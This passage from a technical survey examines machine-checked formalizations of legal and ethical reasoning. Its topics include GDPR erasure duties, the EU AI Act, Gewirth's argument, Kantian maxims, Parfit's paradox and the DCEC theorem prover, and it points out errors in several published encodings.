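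- Erasure: if the GDPR protects an item and the controller has processed it unlawfully, the controller ought to erase it.
- Keeping: it ought to be that if the GDPR protects an item and the controller has processed it lawfully, the controller does not erase it.
- Breach: the controller has processed d1 unlawfully.

The breach holds only in the actual world, and the other five statements hold in every world. Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote the three norms as conditional obligations for system E, in which obligation depends on the best worlds that meet a condition, and the results were very different.

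| Question | Standard deontic logic | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Do the statements have a model? | Nitpick finds none | Nitpick finds one |
| Do they imply falsehood? | metis proves it within milliseconds | The provers time out |
| Must the controller erase d1? | Proved | Not asked |
| Must it keep d1? | Proved | Not asked |
| Is it obligatory to kill Mary? | Proved | Nitpick finds a countermodel |

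The contradiction has the same source as in the four-line version of the rules, but tracing it through the possible worlds shows where each statement is used. Let w be the actual world and v any world that is ideal relative to w.

1. Ownership and Peter hold everywhere, so the GDPR protects d1 in both w and v.
2. The controller has processed d1 unlawfully in w, so Erasure makes it obligatory there to erase d1. Hence the controller erases d1 in v.
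3. Lawfulness also applies in w, so the controller processes d1 lawfully in v.
4. By Keeping, a controller that processes d1 lawfully in v does not erase it there.
5. So the controller both erases and does not erase d1 in v, which is impossible. World w therefore has no ideal world.
6. Axiom D requires every world to have one.

The duty to kill Mary already follows at step 5. If w has no ideal worlds, then Mary is killed in "all of them", because there is none in which she is not killed. Dropping axiom D to allow conflicting obligations would make the statements consistent, but the duty to kill Mary would remain, because the machine's proof of it does not use D.

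The proof that the controller must erase d1 uses only Ownership, Peter, Erasure and Breach, which are consistent together. Someone who asked only about erasure would have received the right answer with a valid proof, and no warning that the same file also implies an obligation to kill. It is therefore prudent to test a rule set for consistency before trusting any verdict from it.

### Finding the smallest clash

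Once the tools have found a contradiction, the designer needs to know which statements cause it. The proof of falsehood gives a first answer by listing the facts it used, which here are all six statements and axiom D. In a file with hundreds of rules, such a list would rule out most of them as causes of this particular contradiction.

The list may still contain facts that are not needed to derive the contradiction, since automatic provers often use more than necessary. Sledgehammer's minimizer looks for such facts by repeatedly calling a prover on subsets of the list. A designer can do the same by hand, removing one statement at a time, trying to prove falsehood from the rest, and putting the statement back only if the proof fails. But the proof may fail just because the prover timed out, which would leave an unneeded rule on the list. If Nitpick finds a model of the other statements, the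 removed one was necessary for the contradiction.

In the data case, the set is minimal because removing any one of the seven makes the rest consistent. Without Lawfulness, for example, the ideal worlds can be ones in which the controller processes d1 unlawfully and erases it. But minimality doesn't show which part to change. The set contains three norms, three factual statements and an axiom of the logic, and the right repair is to replace the logic. A rule set can also contain several separate contradictions, so the designer has to run the check again after each repair.

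### The same rules in system E

The three ranked worlds used earlier to test system E satisfy all three norms for d1. Suppose the GDPR protects only d1, so the norms require nothing for d2, and nobody kills Mary in the best world. Then killing her is not obligatory, and the same ranked worlds are a countermodel to the claim that it is.

The countermodel for Mary is better evidence than the successful consistency check. System E allows structures with no best worlds. Such a structure would pass the consistency check, even though the three norms and a duty to kill Mary all hold in it trivially. A countermodel to the duty to kill Mary must contain at least one best world, so it shows that the norms can hold without making everything obligatory.

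The run in system E does not check whether the company must erase d1, which is the question that matters most to the company. E does not support the unconditional duty, so the user would have to ask whether the company must erase d1 given that it was processed unlawfully. Benzmüller and colleagues present the experiment as a first step and call for libraries of harder benchmarks.

### Testing a logic

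The same tools can test the logic itself. Benzmüller and colleagues asked what happens in system E if betterness is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Isabelle proved that this assumption makes the following axiom, known as CV, valid:

(O(q/p) ∧ ¬O(¬r/p)) → O(q/p ∧ r)

Adding a permitted detail to the circumstances does not cancel an obligation. If q ought to hold given p, and p does not make r forbidden, then q still ought to hold given both p and r.

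To prove this, let b be a best p-world where r holds, which exists because p does not make r forbidden. Let v be any best world among those where both p and r hold. Then v is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as every p-world. By transitivity, v is also a best p-world, so q holds in it.

The axiom does not in turn force betterness to be transitive, since Nitpick found a structure in which CV holds and betterness is not transitive. The test in the Isabelle file assumes CV for only one choice of p, q and r, so it is weaker than it looks. But an example with three worlds confirms the conclusion. In it, x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and no other pairs are related, so betterness is not transitive. No world is at least as good as itself, so there are never any best worlds, every conditional obligation holds trivially, and CV is true for every choice of formulas.

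### Logics that need infinitely many worlds

Nitpick can only return finite models, so it is no use for a logic that has only infinite ones. This was a problem with STIT ("sees to it that") logics, which describe what an agent brings about and are therefore attractive for laws that place duties on particular parties. Benzmüller and colleagues report that a student, Meder, embedded a temporal STIT logic in HOL and that the model finders returned no result on examples like the data rules. They attribute this to the logic's need for infinite models.

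Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, a master's thesis from Bamberg, met the same obstacle with a related logic that adds obligations for individual agents. Sledgehammer proved most of the logic's published axioms. For five of them it found no proof and Nitpick found no counterexample, and Nitpick also found no model of the logic as a whole. Lawniczak traced the trouble to three assumptions:

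- Every world has a later world.
- If y is later than x, and z is later than y, then z is later than x.
- No world is later than any of its alternatives, and every world counts as an alternative to itself.

Lawniczak concluded that the logic presumably has only infinite models, and a short argument confirms this. From any world, one can always move to a later one. No world can come up twice in this sequence, because it would then be later than itself, which the assumptions exclude. Every model therefore contains infinitely many worlds.

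Lawniczak also tried weakening the third assumption so that a world could be later than itself. Nitpick immediately found a one-world model, but it also found counterexamples to four of the five unsettled axioms, so the change had produced a different logic.

The alternative was to extend Carmo and Jones's logic with duties for particular agents. In one version, every type of agent has its own set of relations between worlds. Nitpick found models of this version with up to two worlds, and contrary-to-duty norms worked. A more flexible version treats the agent as a variable, so it can state duties for groups of agents that share a feature. Nitpick found a one-world model of this version, but no two-world model until Lawniczak removed some of the axioms. A one-world model cannot represent a breach, because in this logic whatever is obligatory in such a model also happens.

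### Who has a right to know

Most duties in the data rules arise from events such as unlawful processing, but a request can also create one. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people may ask a company whether it processes their data and why, and the company must answer. Recital 63 says that this right should not harm trade secrets or the copyright in software.

*Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties* (Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues, 2025) automates the Dynamic Logic of the Right to Know (LRK), which describes exchanges where a person asks a company for information. A model of LRK records which worlds the person cannot tell apart, which questions they are entitled to have answered, and which states of knowledge would be ideal for them to reach. When the person asks such a question, the model drops every ideal state that leaves it unanswered. The company must announce any fact that holds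 throughout every ideal state that further announcements could bring about.

Lawniczak and colleagues pass the relations between worlds to each formula as arguments, much as Benzmüller's heavyweight embedding does. This lets a question change the model. They proved by hand that their embedding is faithful.

One example uses three facts: a company processes a woman's data, it does so to place advertisements, and it uses proprietary software with a certain mechanism, X. Each fact can be true or false, which gives eight worlds. The example tests 24 statements about possible rights and duties, before the woman asks any questions and after three sequences of questions. Sledgehammer proved 12 of the statements, and Nitpick then found countermodels to the other 12. The woman has a right to know about the processing and its purpose from the start, but the company has no duty to tell her until she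 asks. If she asks about mechanism X, no duty arises.

In the countermodel for that last case, one ideal state contains two worlds. The company processes her data for advertising in both, but the software uses X in only one. She can therefore reach an ideal state without learning about X, so the company does not have to tell her.

The eight worlds, the permitted questions and the ideal states were specified by hand, and the tools computed how the duties change as she asks. This is useful in a longer exchange, where such changes are easy to get wrong, but the hardest legal judgment, that X is a protected secret under the GDPR, was part of the input. LRK also covers only one person asking and one answering.

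### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) examine what a logic would need to express to represent the Act. Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are easy to express, but the Act also contains contrary-to-duty norms, duties for particular parties, conditions about what a party believes, deadlines and sequences of events, exceptions, and vague phrases such as "strictly necessary". A single sentence often combines several of these.

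They encoded only a small part of the Act's 113 articles. The published files cover three of the prohibited practices in Article 5 and two contrary-to-duty cases, one about providers of high-risk systems and one about importers. The prohibited practices include manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. For these, they described a sample system, and Sledgehammer proved the expected conclusion. When they left out part of the description, Nitpick found a counterexample. A person still has to decide whether a real system is manipulative and whether the harm is significant.

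Encoding the contrary-to-duty cases also meant simplifying them. Article 20 requires providers to act when they "consider or have reason to consider" that their system breaks the rules. The encoded version requires action whenever the system does break them, whether or not the provider has reason to think so.

Lawniczak's thesis repeated the comparison from the data case with a draft of the Act. A provider must ensure that a high-risk system complies, and must inform the authorities if it does not. In standard deontic logic, Sledgehammer proved falsehood in at most 46 milliseconds, which implied a duty for the system to "kill everyone". In Carmo and Jones's logic, Nitpick found a model, and the tools gave the right answer about informing the authorities.

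This is weaker evidence against standard deontic logic than it appears. The contradiction arises only if providers of compliant systems must not inform the authorities, a norm that Lawniczak inferred and the Act does not state. In discussing a similar case, Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". With "need not", the rules are consistent even in standard deontic logic. In the data case, by contrast, the duty to keep lawfully processed data comes from an actual agreement.

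The thesis also encodes an exception. The draft prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public places unless the use is strictly necessary for certain objectives. Lawniczak wrote one rule that prohibits a system if it serves a listed objective without being strictly necessary for it, and another that lifts the prohibition if it is strictly necessary. Both test cases, which concern a targeted search, gave the correct result.

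Two other cases would expose problems in the encoded rules. A police system that serves none of the listed objectives should be illegal, but the encoded rule covers only systems that serve one, so Nitpick would find a countermodel to the prohibition. And if a system serves two listed objectives but is strictly necessary for only one of them, one rule prohibits it and the other implies that it is not prohibited. A consistency check on the rules alone would miss this contradiction, because the rules have a model in which no such system exists. Someone has to think of the case and describe it before the tools can find the contradiction.

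## Ethical and legal theories checked in a proof assistant

Philosophers argue for the duties they propose, unlike the data rules and the AI Act, which impose duties without argument. The same tools can check whether a philosopher's moral conclusion follows from its premises.

### Gewirth's argument for universal rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive human rights solely from the fact that people act for purposes. His Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) requires every agent to respect its own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people its actions affect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, freedom means controlling one's behavior by unforced choice, and well-being covers whatever successful action generally requires, including life, health, education, and income.

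Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle. They kept six steps, with the numbering of Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book on the argument:

- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose E. By definition, this makes me a "prospective purposive agent".
- (2) E is good, in the sense that I value it.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
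- (4) My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
- (5) I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being.
- (13) Every prospective purposive agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" has no moral content in step 2, since a burglar also values his purpose. A claim right is a right that places duties on others. In the encoding, a has a claim right to φ when it ought to be that nobody interferes with a's having φ:

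RightTo(a, φ) = O(∀b. ¬InterferesWith(b, φ a))

The argument is in the first person, and every agent is supposed to find its steps undeniable. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, model this with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here". In this logic, a sentence's truth depends on both a world and a context, which specifies the speaker and the world they are speaking in. A sentence is valid in Kaplan's sense, or a priori, if it is true in every context at that context's own world. "I am speaking" is valid in this sense but not necessary, because the speaker could have kept silent.

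They combine Kaplan's contexts with Carmo and Jones's logic and use its "ideal" obligations, which concern what is possible in principle. An ideal obligation must be possible both to fulfill and to violate. The logic also has a narrower notion of possibility, which covers only what the actual situation leaves open.

Gewirth supplies three premises. Whatever purpose people act on is good for them, whatever they need for a good purpose is also good for them, and everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. These premises do not lead from goods to rights, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others:

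- Agency: whoever is an agent is one a priori.
- Contingency: everyone can have freedom and well-being, and everyone can lack them.
- Duty: if φ is possible, then O(φ/φ is a priori good for a).
- Ought to can: if φ ought to be, then it ought to be that φ is open in the actual situation.
- Interference: someone interferes with φ exactly when φ is not open.

The proof is then short. Freedom and well-being are a priori good for me, so by Duty I ought to have them. It follows that they ought to be open to me. By Interference, this means it ought to be that nobody interferes with them, so I have a claim right to them. Since "I" stands for an arbitrary individual, the conclusion holds for everyone. Isabelle checks the proof in under a second, and Nitpick finds a model of the axioms with one individual and two worlds. In the first version, each agent claims only its own right. In a stronger version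 from April 2019, each agent must also grant the right to all others.

Duty is much stronger than it looks, although Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the gaps they filled as minor. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(q/p) can be true only if p and q hold together in some world. The condition in Duty, that φ is a priori good for a, is either true in every world or false in every world. Duty states the conditional obligation for every possible φ, so the condition must be true for every possible φ. Everything possible is therefore a priori good for everyone, and whatever could either happen or fail to happen ought to happen.

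Contingency implies that people can lack freedom and well-being, so the steps that gave everyone a claim right to these goods also give everyone a claim right to be without them. The axioms remain consistent only because this logic allows conflicting obligations.

The effect on the proof can be seen in the commented Isabelle file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, where the proof uses Duty to establish that there is a good purpose and does not refer back to steps 1 and 2. The machine-checked result is that every individual has the right, whether or not that individual ever acts for a purpose, so the proof does not depend on Gewirth's starting point.

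Changing Duty slightly, to "if φ is possible and a priori good for someone, then φ ought to be", repairs this. Being possible no longer makes anything good. The PGC still follows, but the derivation now needs step 1 and the Agency axiom, because an agent's freedom and well-being are a priori good only if the agent acts for some purpose in every context.

Even the repaired version contains premises that a critic can reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the agent's first claim, which is prudential and protects only the agent's own interests, from the moral claim about all agents. The encoding uses a single "ought" for both, so Duty turns "good for me" into a requirement on everybody. Interference is also too broad, because it implies that somebody has interfered whenever a person's well-being becomes impossible, even if the cause is an earthquake.

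The step from "I" to everyone is also disputed. *Reason and Morality* (1980), a University of Notre Dame dissertation that criticizes Gewirth, finds that his argument relies centrally on a principle of universalizability. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller count it in Gewirth's favor that the formal proof has no separate principle of this kind. But the proof doesn't need one, because its axioms already apply to everyone.

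The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, strictly, Gewirth's argument shows what rational agents must believe about rights, not that anyone has them. This limitation matters less if the aim is to constrain a reasoning machine. Kornai proposed in 2014 that an artificial general intelligence bound by the PGC would always respect human rights. However, a machine reasoning from the axioms as published could justify violating a right as easily as respecting it.

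### Kant's test for maxims

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds about 100 lines to an existing Isabelle embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic. These lines encode Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which permits acting only on a maxim that one can will as a law for everyone.

A maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. For example, someone who is short of money (C) might borrow some with a false promise to pay it back (A), so as to get cash easily (G). The test then uses four definitions:

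- A person s wills the maxim if C → A(s) holds, so that s performs the act whenever the circumstances arise.
- The maxim is universalized if everyone wills it.
- It is effective for s if the goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim.
- It is not universalizable if universalizing it makes it ineffective.

Singh's new axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. It follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who considers a maxim bad if it defeats its own purpose when everyone adopts it. An older reading prohibits only maxims that become impossible to act on once everyone adopts them. It cannot condemn a mother who kills her crying children in order to sleep, because killing remains possible however many people do it. On Korsgaard's reading the maxim fails, because if all mothers acted this way, the mother might herself have died as an infant.

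To show that lying is wrong, Singh assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, so universal lying defeats the goal and the axiom prohibits lying. Singh also reports proofs that joking is permissible, since a joke does not depend on belief, and that one may lie to a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding.

Singh tested the system against eight properties that a Kantian theory should have. For instance, obligations should never contradict each other, and an obligation on one person should apply to everyone. The base logic passed none of the tests. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, which Singh implemented for the comparison, passed two, and Singh's own version passed all eight.

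The definition of a well-formed maxim undermines these results. Singh found that the axiom led to a contradiction unless it excluded maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. To exclude such maxims, the definition requires both ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) in every world. But ¬(C → G) is true only where C is true and G is false. So for any well-formed maxim, the circumstances hold in every world, s never performs the act, and the goal is never achieved.

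Since s never wills such a maxim, not everyone can will it. The statement "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is then trivially true, so the axiom prohibits the maxim. As printed, the system therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about jokes.

Isabelle proved that joking is permissible from contradictory assumptions. The axiom can only yield prohibitions, so the permission must come from elsewhere. The recorded proof cites neither the axiom nor the assumption about trust, and uses only the assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and that it describes a joke. Since the axiom prohibits the same maxim, no maxim can satisfy these assumptions, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction. In comments on the murderer case, Singh also acknowledges that its proof does not use the assumptions about belief.

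Three of the eight tests require the system to prohibit something, but none requires it to permit an innocent maxim, so they could not have caught the problem. The intended definition was probably weaker, requiring only that the circumstances can hold without the act and without the goal. Adopting that version would require rerunning the consistency check and the tests.

A corrected system would still depend on how people describe an action. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes Kant's test because few people share the name. Singh also discusses a man who wants to marry the man he hopes to spend his life with, and who gives "being a man" as the circumstance in his maxim. Critics say this maxim fails because sexual reproduction would end if all men adopted it. Kantians reply that the relevant circumstance is loving a man, and that the maxim passes when described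 that way. Singh acknowledges as a limitation that the program cannot choose between the two descriptions.

### Parfit's mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, from 1984, holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Anyone who judges populations by their total well-being has to accept this, because enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life.

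Parent and Benzmüller encoded a smaller puzzle, the mere addition paradox, which leads to the repugnant conclusion when repeated. Everyone in population A has a very good life. A+ consists of the same people plus an extra group whose lives are worth living but less good. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ and below that in A. Three claims seem plausible:

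- A is better than B. Otherwise, repeating the comparison leads to the repugnant conclusion.
- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A+, because it has more well-being and distributes it equally.

Parent and Benzmüller translate claims that compare populations into conditional obligations and permissions in system E. "X is at least as good as Y" becomes "X is permitted, given X or Y", and "X is better than Y" adds that Y is forbidden under the same condition. This translation separates betterness between populations from the ranking of possible worlds used to define it, two relations that philosophers often treat as one.

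If the ranking of worlds is transitive, Sledgehammer proves that the three claims are jointly inconsistent. Without transitivity, Nitpick finds a model with three worlds in which an A-world is better than a B-world, the B-world is better than an A+-world, and the A-world and the A+-world are equally good. One world in Nitpick's model contains both A and A+, because the encoding doesn't make the populations mutually exclusive, but the same ranking works with one population per world.

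The philosopher Larry Temkin had already proposed giving up transitivity, which many consider too radical. Parent and Benzmüller tested three weaker conditions:

- Acyclicity allows no circle in which each world is strictly better than the next.
- Quasi-transitivity makes "strictly better" transitive but not "equally good".
- An interval order allows for differences too small to notice, so that x may equal y, and y equal z, without x equaling z.

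They tested each condition under the three truth conditions for obligation described earlier. Two of these use the best worlds, defined either as those at least as good as all others ("optimal") or as those with none better ("maximal"). Lewis's version does not use best worlds.

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
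| Acyclic | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Quasi-transitive | Consistent | Contradiction in finite models | Consistent |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Transitive | Contradiction | Contradiction in finite models | Contradiction |
| Transitive, all worlds comparable | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Parent and Benzmüller conclude that acyclicity and quasi-transitivity each avoid the paradox under either truth condition, but their results for maximal worlds contain an exception. Under the optimal reading, quasi-transitivity also fails to avoid the paradox in finite models where all worlds are comparable. In those models "optimal" and "maximal" mean the same, so the contradiction for maximal worlds applies. The model Nitpick found for quasi-transitivity under the optimal reading must therefore contain worlds that cannot be compared.

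The provers established the contradiction for models with up to seven worlds and timed out on larger ones, so Parent and Benzmüller proved the result for all finite models by hand. Their proof starts with an A+-world that has nothing above it among the worlds that contain A or A+. Since B is better than A+, some B-world must lie above it. Since A is better than B, something must lie above that B-world too. By transitivity, this new world is also above the original A+-world, so it cannot contain A or A+ and must be another B-world. The same reasoning applies to it, and so on without end.

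A philosopher could therefore keep transitivity by accepting an endless sequence of better and better worlds. Parent and Benzmüller find this questionable, because obligations hold trivially where there are no best worlds.

The paradox is harder to escape than the table suggests. Anyone who keeps all three claims must say that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A is not better than A+. Betterness between populations is therefore not transitive in any model where the claims hold, whatever condition the ranking of worlds satisfies. Those who found Temkin's proposal too radical were presumably thinking of betterness between populations, so they still have to give up one of the claims. A total utilitarian denies that A is better than B, and someone who cares about average well-being holds that A is better than A+.

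### Values in property law

Courts also have to rank considerations that pull in different directions. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, encode a theory by Lomfeld, a legal philosopher, on which a legal rule expresses a preference between values. The theory arranges four basic values in two opposing pairs and divides each into two legal principles:

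| Basic value | Principles |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Individual choice, responsibility |
| Security | Stability, reliance |
| Utility | Efficiency, gain |
| Equality | Fairness, equity |

Benzmüller and colleagues embed a modal logic of preferences in Isabelle/HOL to represent rules that rank values. Freedom opposes security, and utility opposes equality. Each rule ranks some values under certain conditions, with no fixed ranking or numerical weights. In one of their examples, health security outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. They also link values to the parties, so that a ruling for one side promotes different values from a ruling for the other.

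They apply the theory to disputes over wild animals, a standard test in research on AI and law. The most famous is *Pierson v. Post*, decided in New York in 1805. Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. The court ruled for Pierson because pursuit alone does not make a wild animal anyone's property. It argued that a clear rule would prevent quarrels. The dissenting judge wanted to reward hunters for pursuing a harmful animal.

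In Lomfeld's terms, the majority appealed to stability and the dissent largely to utility. One can write the majority's view as a conditional preference: if the animal is wild and the pursuer has not caught it, stability for the person who took it outweighs utility for the pursuer. The fox was wild, Post had not caught it and Pierson had, so the preference applies and favors Pierson. If Post had caught the fox first, the condition would fail and the preference would not decide the case.

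A prover can confirm that the ruling follows, and the preference gives the reason for it. But the dissenting judge could have written the opposite preference and obtained an equally valid proof for Post. The formalization shows where the judges disagreed but does not settle who was right.

### What a checked proof establishes

The fox case raises the main objection to this line of work, which is that a checked proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Anyone who doubted the conclusion can doubt the axioms instead. Mathematicians can mostly ignore this problem because they share a small set of axioms, but in ethics researchers write new axioms for each project, often with the desired conclusion in mind.

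Fuenmayor and Benzmüller were looking for premises that would complete Gewirth's proof, and in their file's comments they describe Duty as the weakest one they could find so far. Such a search can end with any premise strong enough to complete the proof, including one that makes every contingent statement obligatory. Isabelle accepted the proof and Nitpick confirmed that the axioms were consistent, so the theory passed both checks that a reader would normally ask about.

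The best reply is that explicit axioms make such errors possible to find. Gewirth's text moves from "necessary goods" to "rights" within a sentence, and philosophers have argued about that move for decades. Duty turns the move into a formula with exact consequences, and a few lines of reasoning show that it proves too much. The flaw in Singh's system can also be found only because the definition of a well-formed maxim is precise; an informal condition that circumstances must not "contain" the act would have seemed harmless.

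Provers can do much of this testing themselves. In LogiKEy's method, designers explore what a finished theory implies and revise it if the results are unexpected. As a precedent, the prover Leo-II found in 2013 that the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which had circulated for decades, contradict each other. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to test whether everything true is also obligatory, and it found a countermodel. But they tested only the logic, before adding Gewirth's premises. If they had tested whether the finished theory implies that people have a right to be without freedom, they would have obtained a proof that it does.

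The objection also has less force against some results than others. The proof of the PGC gives no reason to accept the principle to a reader who rejects its axioms. Parent and Benzmüller's contradiction does not depend on accepting the three claims about populations, because it shows only that they are jointly inconsistent with a transitive ranking in system E, on the optimal reading of "best". A reader can still dispute the translation into obligations, but doubting one of the claims does not undermine the result, since anyone who keeps the transitive ranking in that setting must give up at least one of them.

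## The deontic cognitive event calculus and its provers

Applying the doctrine of double effect requires information about what an agent intends, what its action will cause, and which effects bring about which others. The logics embedded in Isabelle so far cover obligation, and in one case knowledge, but none covers both intentions and causes. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute built the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) to express all of these in one language. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) used it to turn the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check.

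### Events, attitudes and duties

DCEC is a first-order logic with typed terms, plus operators for mental attitudes and obligation. The types, called sorts, include agents, moments, events and fluents. A fluent is a condition that can change over time, such as "the data are in storage". An action is an event in which an agent performs an action type, such as "erase", at some moment.

The first-order part is the event calculus, an older AI formalism for working out what is true at a given time. A fluent, meaning a condition that can change over time, holds at a given moment if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. Programmers therefore don't have to state that erasing one file leaves all the others in place.

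Each attitude operator takes an agent, a time and a formula. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B, D, I and P express belief, desire, intention and perception in the same way. One operator can contain another, so B(a, t, K(b, t, φ)) means that a believes that b knows φ.

The obligation operator takes one more argument. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, if φ holds, a ought to make χ true, where χ is a statement that some action happens or does not happen. Let c be the company from the data case, u the statement that it has processed the data unlawfully, and e the statement that it erases the data. The duty to erase is then O(c, t, u, e).

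System E would explain this formula by ranking possible worlds. Bringsjord's group rejects possible worlds and gives the operators meaning only through inference rules, an approach known as proof-theoretic semantics. The main rules are:

- Agents know what they perceive and believe what they know, and whatever they know is true.
- Agents know everything provable from what they know, and believe everything provable from what they believe. Neither knowledge nor belief ever lapses.
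- If a believes φ, a believes that O(a, t, φ, χ), and this obligation really exists, then a knows that it intends χ.

Only the last rule in the list is about obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their conditional operator blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic. It is indeed harder to derive a contradiction from the data rules here, but mostly because so little follows from an obligation. No rule derives one duty from another or excludes conflicting duties.

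In the data case, DCEC yields an intention, whereas E yields only a conditional duty and constrained input/output logic yields a plain duty. In DCEC, a company that believes it has processed the data unlawfully and recognizes its duty to erase them intends to do so. This suits a program that has to act, but it would not help an auditor if the company wrongly believed that its processing was lawful.

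The rules also imply that every intended action takes place, which their designers can hardly have wanted. The list in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) contains a rule that derives "a perceives that the action happens" from "a intends to perform this action". An agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so the action must happen. By the obligation rule, agents then carry out every duty to act that they recognize and whose condition they believe to hold. If the company recognized its duty to process the data lawfully but didn't do so, a prover that used the full list could derive that it did, and could then derive anything from the contradiction. This recreates Chisholm's problem in a different way. The rule about intentions was probably meant for actions already under way. The trolley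 simulations avoid the problem because their obligation concerns deaths instead of actions.

### The owner of the knife

Why add operators to first-order logic instead of treating "knows" as one more predicate? Govindarajulu and Bringsjord answer with a murder case. A detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe. In fact, Moe owns the knife:

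1. Knows(detective, Killer(owner(knife)))
2. ¬Knows(detective, Killer(Moe))
3. Moe = owner(knife)

First-order logic permits replacing any term with an equal one. Replacing owner(knife) with Moe in line 1 gives "the detective knows that the killer is Moe", which contradicts line 2. The three premises could all be true together, so the encoding is wrong. Logicians call a context intensional if such a replacement can make a true statement false. Knowledge, belief, intention and obligation all create intensional contexts.

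Govindarajulu and Bringsjord direct this objection at the earlier automated versions of double effect, which are logic programs. The objection is weaker there than they suggest. The contradiction depends on equating two names, and most logic programs treat different names as referring to different things, so line 3 can't be written in them. This makes the programs somewhat less expressive, but they stay consistent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make the same assumption about names in the simplest version of their test for means.

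The objection also doesn't defeat embeddings that index formulas by worlds. In those, "the detective knows φ" means that φ holds in every world the detective can't rule out. Moe owns the knife in the actual world, but somebody else owns it in some of the worlds the detective can't rule out, so line 3 doesn't justify the replacement inside "knows". The contradiction returns only if a designer declares that the knife has the same owner in every world.

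Even a first-order language can use this method. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) represents duties in the situation calculus, a relative of the event calculus, using a first-order relation between situations that serves as the relation between worlds. It extends an earlier treatment of obligations, which adapted a treatment of knowledge. The knife example therefore shows that a careless encoding of attitudes fails, but not that a reasoner needs a special modal prover.

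### How ShadowProver works

DCEC does have such a prover, called ShadowProver. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe two simpler designs that they rejected. One treats the operators as predicates, which is fast but runs into the knife problem. The other writes out the whole proof system in first-order logic, which is accurate but slow. ShadowProver instead alternates between an ordinary first-order prover, SNARK, and the modal rules:

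1. Replace every formula that begins with a modal operator by a single new symbol, its "shadow". Identical formulas get the same symbol.
2. Ask the first-order prover whether the goal follows. If it does, stop and return the proof.
3. If not, go back to the original formulas and apply the modal rules to add new ones, including conclusions that agents could draw from their own beliefs.
4. If this adds nothing, report failure. Otherwise start again.

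In the knife case, lines 1 and 2 become two unrelated symbols, p and ¬q. SNARK has no access to the names inside them, so it can't replace owner(knife) with Moe, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

The data case shows the loop at work. Suppose that whenever the company intends to erase data, it alerts its backup team (n). The premises are:

- B(c, t, u), with shadow p1
- B(c, t, O(c, t, u, e)), with shadow p2
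- O(c, t, u, e), with shadow p3
- I(c, t, e) → n, with shadow p4 → n

The goal is n. SNARK receives p1, p2, p3 and p4 → n, and finds no proof. The obligation rule then adds K(c, t, I(c, t, e)), which means that the company knows that it intends to erase the data. The shadow of this formula is p5, and SNARK fails again because p5 and p4 are different symbols. The rule that known things are true then adds I(c, t, e), whose shadow is p4, and SNARK proves n on the third call.

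A user learns much less from a failed search than from a proof. The first-order prover may run forever, and so may the outer loop, since common knowledge alone produces an endless series of the form "a knows that b knows that a knows". Bringsjord and colleagues explained in 2024 that, in practice, the program stops after a preset time. It has no tool like Nitpick to return a countermodel. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) makes a similar criticism of a 2005 prover from the same group, which did not address correct termination, explicit proofs or explanations of failed searches. The paper provides all three for a family of deontic STIT logics.

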